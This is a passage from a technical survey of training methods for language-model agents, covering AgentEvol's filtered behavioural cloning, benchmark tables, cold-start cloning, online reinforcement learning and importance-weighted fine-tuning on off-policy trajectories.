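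Restarting from the initial agent also weakens the guarantee when the fit is incomplete. When training starts from π_old, even partial progress towards q improves the policy. The initial agent is usually further from q than π_old is, so if training stops before making up that distance, the new agent could be worse than the one that collected the data. A complete fit would not be affected, because the best fit is the same wherever training starts.

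In 2025, Xi and colleagues published a conference version of the paper that calls the method AgentSTaR. This version leaves out the variational derivation and describes the method as filtering out imperfect trajectories and fine-tuning on the rest, which more accurately describes the experiments.

### Results on 11 environments

The main comparison is with an agent that cloned a larger set of 14,485 expert trajectories. Xi and colleagues built this set by trying to get an expert solution for every task, and they treat the resulting agent as the upper limit for cloning. AgentEvol had only the smaller expert set, the tasks and their automatic scores. The table shows success rates in per cent, except for SciWorld and BabyAI, where it shows the average reward out of 100.

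| Environment | Test tasks | Untrained | Small cloning set | Large cloning set | AgentEvol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 200 | 0.5 | 66.5 | 73.5 | 76.5 |
| ALFWorld | 200 | 2.0 | 77.5 | 83.0 | 88.0 |
| TextCraft | 100 | 0 | 44.0 | 60.0 | 64.0 |
| SciWorld | 200 | 0.8 | 26.4 | 74.5 | 38.0 |
| BabyAI | 90 | 0.2 | 69.3 | 74.2 | 82.7 |
| Maze | 25 | 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Wordle | 25 | 0 | 12.0 | 36.0 | 12.0 |
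| Weather | 20 | 0 | 25.0 | 45.0 | 25.0 |
| Movie | 20 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 60.0 |
| TODOList | 20 | 0 | 45.0 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| BIRD | 200 | 1.5 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 9.0 |

AgentEvol started from a model trained on the small cloning set. It improved on that model in eight environments and made no difference in the other three. Compared with a model trained on the large cloning set, it did better in seven environments, tied in one and did worse in three.

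Several of AgentEvol's wins are too small to mean much. It beats cloning on the large set by a single task on TODOList and BIRD, and by six tasks out of 200 on WebShop. That WebShop lead is 3 points, about the standard error of each score. The gains over cloning on the small set are larger and more convincing, at 10 points on WebShop and 20 on TextCraft.

Results with other models support the same conclusion. With a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, AgentEvol scored 4.5 to 10 points higher than cloning on the large set in all four environments tested. With a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model, AgentEvol scored slightly higher in three environments but lower on ALFWorld, 54.5 to 62.5.

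AgentEvol trailed by the most on SciWorld, where it scored 38.0 and the agent trained on the large cloning set scored 74.5. The SciWorld demonstrations came from the simulator's own solutions because the models of the time performed too poorly to provide them, with GPT-4-Turbo scoring only 14.4. The large cloning set therefore contained solutions that an agent would rarely find by itself, whereas AgentEvol could add only solutions that its own agent had found. SciWorld also has the longest demonstrations, at about 20 turns on average, which gives an attempt more chances to fail.

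It is less clear why Maze, Wordle and Weather did not improve. The agent passed three of 25 tasks in Maze, three of 25 in Wordle and five of 20 in Weather, before and after the four rounds. A modest gain might not show up in such small test sets. A low starting point cannot fully explain the results, because the agent started even lower on Movie and rose from one success in 20 to 12. If the cut-off at 1 did reject every success in Maze and Wordle, that would explain those two results, but BabyAI must then have had a more lenient rule.

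In Movie, the cloned agents used more than 10 of the 12 allowed turns on average, while the AgentEvol agent used 3.2, so the cloned agents had probably learned to call the tools but not to stop and give an answer. Training on successful attempts could correct this quickly, because an attempt that never gives an answer cannot succeed. Attempts also became shorter in ALFWorld (from 16.4 to 14.0 turns) and BabyAI (from 6.7 to 4.3).

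In these results for 2024 models, the final AgentEvol agent beat GPT-4-Turbo in four environments and lost to it in seven. GPT-4-Turbo had examples in its prompt but no fine-tuning. On Wordle, it scored 88 and the AgentEvol agent scored 12.

### Which parts of the loop matter

Xi and colleagues varied parts of the method in four environments. The AgentEvol scores differ slightly from those in the main table.

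| Variant | WebShop | ALFWorld | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cloning set only | 66.5 | 77.5 | 69.3 | 44.0 |
| AgentEvol, one attempt per task | 77.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 65.0 |
| Two attempts per task | 76.0 | 88.0 | 83.1 | 67.0 |
| Three attempts per task | 78.5 | 89.0 | 83.6 | 68.0 |
| Exploring only the cloning tasks | 70.0 | 80.5 | 70.7 | 49.0 |
| DPO with failed attempts | 75.0 | 86.5 | 78.3 | 58.0 |

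The range of tasks made the biggest difference. When the agent explored only the tasks in the expert data, it kept between a tenth and a third of the gain. An agent learns little from its own solution to a task when it already has an expert's, but a success on a new task works like a new demonstration. Much of AgentEvol's improvement therefore seems to come from covering more tasks, which didn't require an expert to solve them because the environment scored the agent's attempts. This would also explain why the large cloning set, which covers most of the same tasks, often produced similar results.

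Making more attempts per task helped much less. Tripling the number of attempts raised the scores by 0.7 to 3 points.

More rounds helped at first, but the gains levelled off, so Xi and colleagues stopped at four. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, isolated the effect of repeated rounds on a counting task that the model answers in one turn. With 192 samples per problem in both cases, drawing them all at the start gave a test accuracy of 66.9%, while splitting them into three rounds, each drawn from the latest model, gave 70.1%. The later rounds used a better sampling policy, as the theory of repeated updates suggests.

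The two choices intended to limit drift also helped. Performance fluctuated when each round's attempts were combined with those of the previous round instead of with the expert data. The 2025 version also tested continuing training from the latest agent instead of restarting each round. Performance improved faster at first but often fell in later rounds, which Xi and colleagues suspect was due to overfitting. Restarting gives up some of the theoretical guarantee but discards what the model memorised in earlier rounds.

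The DPO variant also learns from failed attempts, by pairing them with successful ones, and adds a cloning loss of equal weight to keep training stable. It improved on the cloned agent but did worse than AgentEvol in all four environments, and training it took 4.3 times the resources. Song and colleagues improved their agents with similar pairs, but they trained a separate agent for each environment. Xi and colleagues conclude that learning from pairs is harder across many tasks. They tested only one DPO set-up, which is not enough to show that failed attempts have no value for training.

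### From AgentEvol to online reinforcement learning

The 2025 version also compared AgentEvol with PPO, which updates the policy as it collects new attempts. PPO was unstable when trained on several environments together, so each environment got its own PPO agent. These agents scored 68.0 on WebShop, 83.5 on ALFWorld and 69.8 on BabyAI, all below the single AgentEvol agent, and training them took 15 times as many resources. A baseline labelled reward-weighted regression took the same resources as AgentEvol and nearly matched it on BabyAI (82.1), but scored only 68.0 on WebShop and 76.5 on ALFWorld. The paper gives no settings for this baseline, so the reason for the gap is unknown.

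AgentEvol also did slightly better on ALFWorld tasks unlike those in training, scoring 67.5, compared with 60.8 for the model trained on the small cloning set and 64.9 for the one trained on the large set. On unfamiliar BabyAI tasks, it scored 6.2, the same as the model trained on the small set.

Two months after the conference version appeared, members of the same group moved to online reinforcement learning. In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained newer models, Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, without a cloning stage. Their main results use GRPO. On SciWorld, where AgentEvol had compared poorly with cloning, reinforcement learning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 1.5 to 50.5.

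Training on long tasks was still difficult. When the agent answered questions with a search engine and was allowed 10 turns per attempt, it improved quickly and then collapsed. A limit of five turns kept training stable, but performance stopped improving early. Xi and colleagues therefore started with a low limit and raised it in stages, a method they call ScalingInter-RL. The table shows its effect on the 7-billion-parameter model.

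| Environment | Untrained | ScalingInter-RL |
|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 1.5 | 57.0 |
| TextCraft | 42.0 | 91.0 |
| BabyAI | 66.7 | 96.7 |
| Question answering with search | 18.8 | 38.3 |
| WebArena (realistic websites) | 9.8 | 26.0 |

AgentGym-RL does not compare online reinforcement learning with AgentEvol on the same model, although its software includes AgentEvol as an option, so these scores do not show that online reinforcement learning is better. Qwen2.5 is stronger than Llama-2-Chat and could solve many BabyAI and TextCraft tasks before training. The paper does show that cloning is not always necessary and that the instability seen with PPO was not inevitable.

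### Filtered trajectories in 2026 pipelines

Filtered fine-tuning remains common, and *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls it a standard way to train language-model agents. It was the whole method in AgentEvol, but several 2026 pipelines use it once, to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, often with trajectories from a stronger model.

In *Marathoner*, for example, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent designed to work for many hours at a time. They built programming tasks from real changes to software projects on GitHub and counted a task as solved only if the agent's code passed every test. They had a stronger model, Kimi K3, attempt the tasks using three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). This produced 40,820 successful trajectories, about a third from each harness. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on these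 trajectories and then trained it with GRPO on 8,000 tasks, with eight attempts at each.

The first stage is filtered behavioural cloning rather than self-improvement, because the smaller model trains on Kimi K3's successful trajectories. The target can therefore contain solutions that it would almost never find, like the simulator's solutions in SciWorld. Filtering also helps check the tasks, because a task that Kimi K3 has solved is at least solvable.

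The finished agent scored 77.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, compared with 43.8 for the model it started from. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, the score rose from 27.3 to 57.2. Zhang and colleagues do not report results for the model after fine-tuning alone, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from each stage. Using trajectories from several harnesses instead of one added 1.4 points on FrontierSWE, a benchmark of 17 very hard engineering problems, and 2.4 on Terminal-Bench.

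*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report from Tencent on a model for robots and other physical agents, filters the model's own output between two stages of reinforcement learning. The first stage teaches the model to reason at length. The resulting model then writes four answers, with reasoning, to each question in a large set. An answer has to score high enough on the reward used in reinforcement learning, and a language model also checks the quality of its reasoning. The filter favours questions on which the accepted answers agree, since a correct answer reached only once may be luck. About a million examples remain.

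The Tencent team's next step resembles AgentEvol's restart. They return to the checkpoint from before supervised fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning has already narrowed the range of outputs from the model that wrote the examples. They train this checkpoint on the filtered examples and on questions with direct answers, then run a second stage of reinforcement learning. They run this cycle only once, and the filtered data are mostly reasoning about single questions rather than long trajectories.

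Other pipelines use smaller amounts of filtered data. *ActICL* (2026) teaches agents to gather the examples and information they need to answer questions about images, training each model on 4,000 of its own successful trajectories. *AgentV-RL* (2026) trains an agent to check solutions to problems, first by fine-tuning it on synthetic trajectories and then with GRPO. Both pipelines exclude tool outputs from the fine-tuning loss.

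*T$^2$PO* (2026) gives a practical reason for the preparatory stage. Early in reinforcement learning, an agent often writes malformed commands, which add noise to the data and can destabilise training. One pass of fine-tuning on the agent's own high-scoring attempts reduces these errors without a stronger teacher. The paper also warns that too much of this fine-tuning starts to weaken the model's reasoning and makes the later reinforcement learning less effective.

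## Why training starts from behavioural cloning

Reward-weighted training can only amplify what a policy already does some of the time. A trajectory with zero probability stays at zero, whatever reward it would earn. Even a solution with nonzero probability gets no weight if it doesn't appear among the agent's sampled attempts, and if every attempt in a round earns 0, there is nothing to fit. Developers therefore usually begin with behavioural cloning, a stage that many papers call a *cold start* or a *warm start*.

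### Solutions too rare to sample

A language model formally gives every text a positive probability, but Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that many correct answers are so unlikely that no realistic number of attempts would find them. They also calculate how high the pass rate could still be after a run of failures. A policy with pass rate p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so after n failures the 95% upper limit on p is roughly 3/n. The limit is 17% after 16 failures and 1 in 2,700 after 8,192.

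Davis and Recht conclude that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce correct answers, no variant of policy gradient will make progress. Behavioural cloning lets the engineer provide correct answers as demonstrations. It raises the probability of the demonstrated solutions, including ones the model would never have found by itself.

Wu and colleagues tested how far reinforcement learning gets past this limit in practice. They compared eight models before and after training, mostly on mathematics, coding and logic questions, and counted a question as solvable if at least one of many attempts succeeded. All eight lost more solvable questions than they gained. One with 1.5 billion parameters, given at least a thousand attempts at each question, gained 48 and lost 175. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, training raised the single-attempt success rate of an earlier version of this model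 from 12% to 96%, but even before training it could solve every puzzle with 2,048 attempts.

These models were trained with policy gradients to answer single questions, so the results may not hold exactly for agents. An exact reward-weighted update with rewards of 0 and 1 would lose no questions, because it multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor of at least 1. The losses must therefore come from limited samples and imperfect fitting. The 48 gains also matter, because questions share the model's parameters and practice on one can make another solvable even if the model has never succeeded at it.

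### The cost of the first success

Long tasks make successes rare even for an agent that usually acts correctly. Suppose a task takes 20 turns and the agent must get every turn right, with the same independent chance of doing so on each.

| Reliability per turn | Pass rate | Average attempts per success | Expected successes in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 1,050,000 | 0.001 |
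| 70% | 0.08% | 1,250 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 87 | 12 |
| 90% | 12% | 8 | 122 |
| 95% | 36% | 3 | 358 |

An agent that is 90% reliable per turn is only 29% more reliable than one at 70%, but it finishes the task about 150 times as often. The 70% agent has a 45% chance of never succeeding in 1,000 attempts. If cloning raises per-turn reliability from 70% to 90%, the first success takes about eight attempts on average instead of 1,250, which makes reward-weighted training practical.

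Real agents can recover from some mistakes, which makes success more likely than in the table, but a single turn that the agent nearly always gets wrong makes it less likely. The Llama-2 model that Song and colleagues used scored 0.0 on ALFWorld before cloning and 60.0 after it, and AgentEvol's untrained model also solved almost nothing. Before cloning, Song and colleagues' model did better on WebShop, where it averaged 17.9 out of 100 with the help of partial credit.

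### What demonstrations supply

Cloning also teaches an agent to write its output in the sometimes elaborate format that its software can read. In *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained agents for social situations such as negotiation to choose among four styles of reasoning, from an immediate reply to a simulation of several strategies. Each output has to open with a marker for the chosen style and follow that style's prescribed steps. The reward is between 0 and 1 for a correctly formatted output and −2 for a malformed one. An untrained model would probably get −2 almost every time, and when all attempts get the same reward, GRPO has no differences to learn from. Wang, Li and colleagues therefore cloned an expert model's outputs first.

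*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts from cloning for a similar reason. Its model sets subtasks, chooses actions and summarises progress. Cloning teaches the model these three roles and their output formats before advantage-weighted regression refines its choices.

The cloned agent can also serve as a reference that limits drift. Song and colleagues write the goal of their training as

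$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where π_ref is the cloned agent. Staying close to a reference helps only if the reference is reasonably good. Their method, which trains on pairs of better and worse attempts, raised the WebShop score from 63.1 to 67.4 after cloning, but without cloning it lowered the score from 17.9 to 12.5. The reference may not be the only cause. Without demonstrations, the better attempt in each pair also came from the untrained agent, so it was often poor.

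Finally, developers can reuse the demonstrations in later rounds, as in AgentEvol. Zhen and colleagues compared training on expert trajectories, on the cloned agent's own trajectories and on a mixture of the two. The mixture worked best. The agent's own attempts contain informative failures but are noisier than the demonstrations. Adding more data helped only up to a point.

### Aviary: demonstrations as the first training data

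In *Aviary*, Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues (2024) used demonstrations to start a loop of filtered behavioural cloning, which they call expert iteration. Aviary is a set of environments, several of them scientific. In one, the agent answers SeqQA benchmark questions about DNA sequences, using tools for designing and assembling DNA. In another, it searches research papers to answer multiple-choice questions from LitQA2.

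In each round of Aviary's training, the agent attempts tasks, and attempts that score above a threshold go into a buffer. Unlike AgentEvol, Aviary keeps the successful attempts from all rounds and continues training the latest model on the whole buffer.

Narayanan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They write that it could not generate successful trajectories before training, although they also report that it solved 1% of SeqQA tasks and 30% of LitQA2 questions. At 1%, one attempt at each of the 500 SeqQA training questions would produce about five successes. They instead filled the buffer with 2,841 successful trajectories from a larger model. The untrained agent would have needed about 280,000 attempts to collect as many, and its successes would probably have covered only the easier questions.

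On SeqQA, cloning produced a large initial jump, and eight further rounds added 14 percentage points. On LitQA2, cloning used 430 trajectories and again accounted for most of the gain. The later rounds, with tasks sampled in proportion to how often the agent failed them, brought test accuracy to 72%. The gain from these rounds was small and could be due to chance, since the test set has only 49 questions. Cloning was an optional shortcut on LitQA2, because the agent's initial pass rate was 30% and it could have started from its own successes.

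The agent lost some of the behaviour it had copied from the larger model. The SeqQA demonstrations were relatively long and relied heavily on simulating DNA assembly. After the later rounds, the agent solved the questions in noticeably different ways, and its trajectories were generally shorter and less varied.

### How much cloning is enough

Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, varied how much cloning came before training with rewards. A model with about 70 billion parameters attempted web tasks, and a model with 7 or 8 billion was trained to imitate its successes. They saved copies of the smaller model at regular intervals during cloning and trained each copy further with rewards. In this second stage, they trained the Llama models with GRPO. For the Qwen models, they found it more stable to use filtered behavioural cloning on the models'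 own successes, so the Qwen results are directly relevant to reward-weighted training.

The tasks came from MiniWoB++, where good solutions take 2 to 5 steps on simple web pages, and WorkArena, where they take 3 to 10 steps in business software. The table shows success rates in per cent on new versions of the training tasks.

| Training | Llama, MiniWoB++ | Qwen, MiniWoB++ | Llama, WorkArena | Qwen, WorkArena |
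|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 32.8 | 8.3 | 5.2 |
| Rewards only | 43.5 | 52.5 | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| Cloning only | 55.2 | 57.0 | 28.4 | 25.0 |
| Cloning, then rewards | 67.2 | 65.0 | 35.4 | 32.5 |

The results fit the support constraint well. Training on rewards alone considerably improved the models on MiniWoB++, where they succeeded about three times in ten before training, but achieved nothing on WorkArena, where they had rarely succeeded. Cloning followed by reward training was best in every column, although the standard errors are 2 to 4 points, so the Qwen gains over cloning alone are less certain than the Llama ones. On entirely new WorkArena tasks, adding reward training after cloning gained only 2 to 4 points.

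The best time to switch was early in cloning, but not at the very start. On new MiniWoB++ tasks, the combined method matched the best result of pure cloning with about 6 exaFLOPs of computation instead of 11 (an exaFLOP here is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). The total includes the large model's failed attempts, which add to the computation needed to produce demonstrations. Vattikonda and colleagues used no penalty for moving away from the cloned agent, because early tests suggested that it slowed training without improving the results.

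Other projects also treat cloning as a short preparation. *Fortune* (2025), which trains models to answer questions about tables by writing spreadsheet formulas, reports that about 500 good examples are generally enough to teach the basic rules, and that more do not necessarily help the later reinforcement learning. This figure comes from experience with one kind of task and would vary with the model and the data.

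The cloning loss is a poor guide to when to stop cloning. *HaPRL* (2026) trains an agent to search images by zooming in on parts of them, and its checkpoints with lower loss frequently got stuck repeating the same crop. *HaPRL* instead ran each checkpoint on 20 new prompts and chose one by how often it answered, how often it selected valid image regions and how long its responses were.

### What cloning costs

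Cloning makes the agent's choices more predictable, so it may find fewer new solutions in later rounds. Vattikonda and colleagues measured a sharp drop in entropy early in cloning and a slower decline afterwards. But lower entropy does not always mean that a model can solve fewer problems. When Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on a fixed dataset, supervised fine-tuning maintained or increased the number of solvable questions on all six benchmarks, while DAPO, a variant of GRPO, reduced it on four. On the Minerva benchmark, DAPO was better with one attempt (41% against 36%), but the supervised model was better with 256 attempts (67% against 55%). Demonstrations can teach a model solutions it would not have found itself, even while they make its usual behaviour more uniform.

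The agent also copies habits that do not help it. Some demonstrations for *HaPRL* were full of phrases about recovering from mistakes, and others repeated long sentences. The cloned agent reproduced both habits as endless loops. *HaPRL* removed about 700 such trajectories from a set of 6,757. Keeping only successful demonstrations does not solve this, because a successful attempt can contain useless steps or even earn its score by cheating.

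A third drawback is that demonstrations don't show the agent how to recover from mistakes the demonstrators never made. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) describes cloned agents as brittle in unfamiliar states. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of making a mistake on each turn and never recovers from one. It would be off course for an average of 3.7 turns on a 20-turn task and 12.8 turns on a 40-turn task, so doubling the task's length more than triples the time off course. If the agent always recovered immediately, the averages would be only 0.4 and 0.8 turns.

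One remedy is DAgger, which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011. In DAgger, the expert says what to do in the situations that the learner actually reaches. Reward-weighted training can help without an expert, because the agent's successes include recoveries from its own mistakes, but only if the agent recovers at least occasionally.

The evidence on unfamiliar situations is mixed. Song and colleagues' cloned agent scored 67.4 on familiar kinds of ScienceWorld tasks and 53.0 on unfamiliar ones, and adding its own successes to the training data raised its score on unfamiliar ones only to 54.3. On ALFWorld, the cloned agent scored higher on unfamiliar tasks (67.2) than on familiar ones (60.0).

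Cloning also needs a demonstrator that can solve the tasks. In Vattikonda and colleagues' experiments, 14 of the 33 WorkArena tasks remained completely unsolved after both stages, partly because the larger model had no solutions to demonstrate. *TRACE* (2026), which trains agents to find the causes of changes in data, gives the demonstrator hints about the cause in difficult cases, which makes successful demonstrations easier to collect.

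### Can a strong model skip cloning?

If a model already succeeds at some attempts on most tasks, training can start from its own successes, and the developer avoids both the expense of demonstrations and the habits the model would learn from them. *AgentGym-RL* supports this view, since its Qwen2.5 agents improved greatly in several environments without a cloning stage. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) also skips cloning in its main experiments. It explains that the Qwen2.5 models it uses already follow instructions well, and that earlier work found only a marginal difference between starting with and without supervised fine-tuning.

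Even a weak model can sometimes learn this way. Song and colleagues had untuned Llama-2 imitate its own better attempts on WebShop, and its score rose from 17.9 to 48.4. Cloning raised the score to 63.1, so self-imitation achieved about two thirds of that gain. After cloning, self-imitation added only half a point.

The case for cloning first is strongest when the model rarely produces the desired behaviour by itself. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* needed supervised examples to teach a model to abandon confused reasoning and start again. GPT-4o created them by inserting faulty steps, followed by a restart, into existing solutions. *ImagineAgent* (2026), which trains a model to use tools when it interprets images of people and objects, first tried reinforcement learning without cloning. The model called its tools less and less often, so the developers added a supervised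 stage. Reward-weighted training could have the same problem. If most early successes don't use tools, imitating the successes makes tool use rarer in the next round.

An "Instruct" model has already learned from many demonstrations during its developer's fine-tuning, so it is also slightly misleading to say that these models need no cloning. Skipping cloning only means adding no demonstrations for the new task. Large agent projects often still add some. *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), on an agent for long research questions, describes a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. This stage trains the agent on filtered trajectories from other strong models and also teaches it to summarise its progress when the history becomes long.

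A developer can check whether a model needs cloning by making several attempts at each training task and counting the tasks with at least one success. The average pass rate is less informative, because an agent with an average of 8% may sometimes solve every task, or may always solve a few and never solve the rest. In the second case, it needs demonstrations or easier versions of the tasks it fails.

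## Training on old trajectories

Once an agent produces successes, its developer has to decide how long to keep training on them. Collecting new attempts takes a lot of time and compute, so the developer may want to train on the same data many times. Sometimes the developer has to reuse old data. *Efficient iterative policy optimization* (Le Roux, 2016) describes an advertising company that could release a new bidding policy only every few hours or days, by which time the current one had produced about a billion samples. A developer who trains on a published dataset may have no access to the model that generated it. In each case, training becomes *off-policy*, meaning that the trajectories come from a different policy than the one being updated.

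### Why progress stops

Reward-weighted training fits the target q, which depends on the sampling policy and stays the same as the model changes. In the WebShop example, the agent at first selected the right option half the time, and the best fit selects it with probability 2/3. Ten more passes over the same data would not change the best fit, but sampling new attempts from the fitted policy would move the target to 4/5. If other training had already raised the probability to 0.9, more passes over the old data would lower it to 2/3.

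When rewards are only 0 or 1 and the environment is deterministic, q contains only successful trajectories, so an old target is not a problem in itself. However, the old data cover only tasks that the old policy solved, so they have no examples of the harder tasks that the improved agent may now be able to solve. Further passes mostly teach the model to memorise the same trajectories.

### Why length makes drift severe

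The lower bound on expected reward replaces the ratio u(τ) = p_π(τ)/p_old(τ) with 1 + log u(τ). The two are almost equal when u is close to 1. But u is a product with one factor for every token the agent wrote, so small changes in token probabilities can move u far from 1. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, u is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000, but the bound replaces it with about 11.

| Agent tokens | Ratio if each token is 1% likelier | Value in the bound | Ratio if each token is 1% less likely | Value in the bound |
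|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 2.70 | 2.00 | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| 1,000 | 20,959 | 10.95 | 0.00004 | −9.05 |

The last two columns show why training pulls the new policy towards old behaviour. A trajectory that the new policy almost never produces adds practically nothing to that policy's expected reward but greatly lowers the bound.

Using the exact ratio creates a different problem. The ratio u averages exactly 1 over everything the old policy might produce, because the new policy's probabilities sum to one. If every training trajectory has a ratio of 21,000, the agent has memorised those trajectories and made similar ones, which the old policy could just as easily have produced, less likely. A high ratio on the training trajectories therefore does not measure how much the agent has improved.

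The ratios become noisy even without memorisation. Suppose the old policy chooses each token from two equally likely options, and the new policy multiplies the probability of one by 1 + δ and the other by 1 − δ. Over T tokens, the average of u² is (1 + δ²)ᵀ, so the effective sample size is the number of attempts divided by (1 + δ²)ᵀ.

| Change per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
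|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 5% | 78% | 8% | almost 0 |
| 10% | 37% | 0.005% | almost 0 |

With a 5% change per token, 100 attempts of 1,000 tokens each are equivalent to about eight. With a 10% change, a developer would need about 21,000 attempts to get the equivalent of one.

### Importance-weighted fine-tuning

Qin and Springenberg propose a compromise called *importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning*, or iw-SFT. It introduces an auxiliary policy, π_aux, between the old policy and the new one. Multiplying and dividing by its trajectory probabilities leaves the expected reward unchanged:

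$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{aux}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{old}}(\tau)}\cdot\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_{\text{aux}}(\tau)}\; r(\tau)\right].$$

The next step applies the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u to the second ratio only:

$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{aux}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{old}}(\tau)}\; r(\tau)\left(1+\log\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_{\text{aux}}(\tau)}\right)\right].$$

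With π_aux held fixed, only log p_π(τ) changes during training, and the environment's factors cancel from the first ratio. The objective is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{aux}}(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau)}\; r(\tau)\log\pi(\tau)\right].$$

This is still weighted likelihood, with one extra factor in the weight. If π_aux is the old policy, the factor is 1 and the method reduces to ordinary reward-weighted training. If π_aux is the current policy, the bound equals the expected reward and has the same gradient. In practice, π_aux is a slightly older copy of the model that the training program updates periodically.

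The underlying bound comes from Le Roux, who used it to fit a policy, made the result the new π_aux, recalculated the weights and fitted again. For the shopping agent, the first fit gives a probability of 2/3 for selecting the option. The two choices then have weights of 4/3 and 1/3, so the second fit gives 4/5 and the third 8/9. Fresh sampling would produce the same steps but would require new attempts.

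Qin and Springenberg demonstrate this on a choice between a lever that always gives a reward and one that does so half the time. A policy trained on successes alone picks the better lever two thirds of the time, while one trained with iw-SFT learns to pick it every time. They describe this as recovering information from the discarded failures, which is possible because the old policy's probabilities are known. If the old policy pulled both levers equally often but one has half as many successes, the missing attempts must have failed.

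Le Roux tested repeated fitting on Cartpole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Each run used ten batches of 25 attempts, with weights capped at 20. Fitting several times per batch worked better than fitting once, until the variance became too high. When no baseline was subtracted from the rewards, fitting many times per batch did not help.

*Efficient Sample Reuse in Policy Gradients with Parameter-based Exploration* (2013) compared methods for reusing old samples on control tasks. A method that did not correct for the change in policy barely improved, because its gradients were biased. Importance weights helped, but progress levelled off after nine rounds. Combining the weights with a baseline to reduce variance gave fast, steady improvement.

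### Keeping the ratios under control

A language model's ratios are too extreme to use directly, so iw-SFT limits them in one of two ways. *Clipping* restricts each token's contribution to a fixed range, then restricts the weight of the whole trajectory. *Smoothing* multiplies the logarithm of each token's ratio by a small number k before adding the logarithms, which raises the trajectory's ratio to the power k. With k = 0, every weight is 1. With k equal to one over the number of tokens, the weight is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so a 1,000-token trajectory with a ratio of 21,000 gets a weight of 1.01.

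The inequality holds for any positive weights, so the objective remains a lower bound on the expected reward after clipping or smoothing. However, the bound no longer equals the expected reward at π_aux, so raising it no longer guarantees an improvement over π_aux.

A simpler variant weights each token only by its own ratio. This corrects for how likely the new policy is to choose that token in that situation, but not for how likely it is to reach the situation. The error is small when the two policies are close and grows as they diverge.

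### The AIME result

For their main experiment, Qin and Springenberg trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions, mostly to hard mathematics problems. The solutions form a public dataset that others had selected from 59,000 candidates for quality and diversity. The paper attributes them to Google's Gemini Flash, whose probabilities are not public, so Qin and Springenberg used the starting Qwen model in place of the sampling policy when calculating ratios. The table compares the trained model with s1.1, which others had trained from the same starting point by ordinary fine-tuning. Budget forcing makes a model think longer by inserting the word "Wait".

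| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1.1 | 56.7% | 94.4% | 60.6% |
| s1.1 with budget forcing | 56.7% | 95.4% | 63.6% |
| iw-SFT, separate token weights | 63.3% | 95.2% | 60.6% |
| iw-SFT | 66.7% | 94.8% | 64.1% |

The 10-point gain on AIME, a mathematics competition, is three more correct answers out of 30. Qin and Springenberg's model card also gives results for the first of the two 2025 exams, where iw-SFT answered eight of 15 questions correctly (53.3%) and s1.1 answered nine (60.0%). Over all 45 questions, iw-SFT leads by 28 to 26, a difference that could easily be chance.

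The design also makes the result a limited test of the theory. The model imitated another model's solutions, so this was behavioural cloning with extra weights. The denominator of each ratio came from the model at the start of training, not the model that wrote the solutions. The weights therefore measured how much more likely each solution had become during training, rather than distance from the true sampling policy.

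The method had a better reference policy in Qin and Springenberg's experiments with simulated robots. They first cloned the whole dataset to estimate the policy that generated it, then trained on the best 10% of trajectories, with the very best appearing more often. Adding importance weights raised the score from 66.2 to 75.8 on mixed-quality data for a walking robot. On five other locomotion datasets, it changed the score by less than 2 points, and expert data left almost no room for improvement.

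### Limiting the size of each step

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie et al., 2025) introduces PSFT, which controls drift by limiting how fast the model can change. PSFT uses the clipping rule from PPO. A token stops contributing to the gradient once it has become 28% more likely than it was under a recent copy of the model. PSFT refreshes this copy every few steps, so the model can still change a lot, but only gradually.

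Refreshing the copy every four steps raised PSFT's score on AIME 2024 to 22.5, from 13.0 with a copy that never changed. The untrained model scored 11.3.

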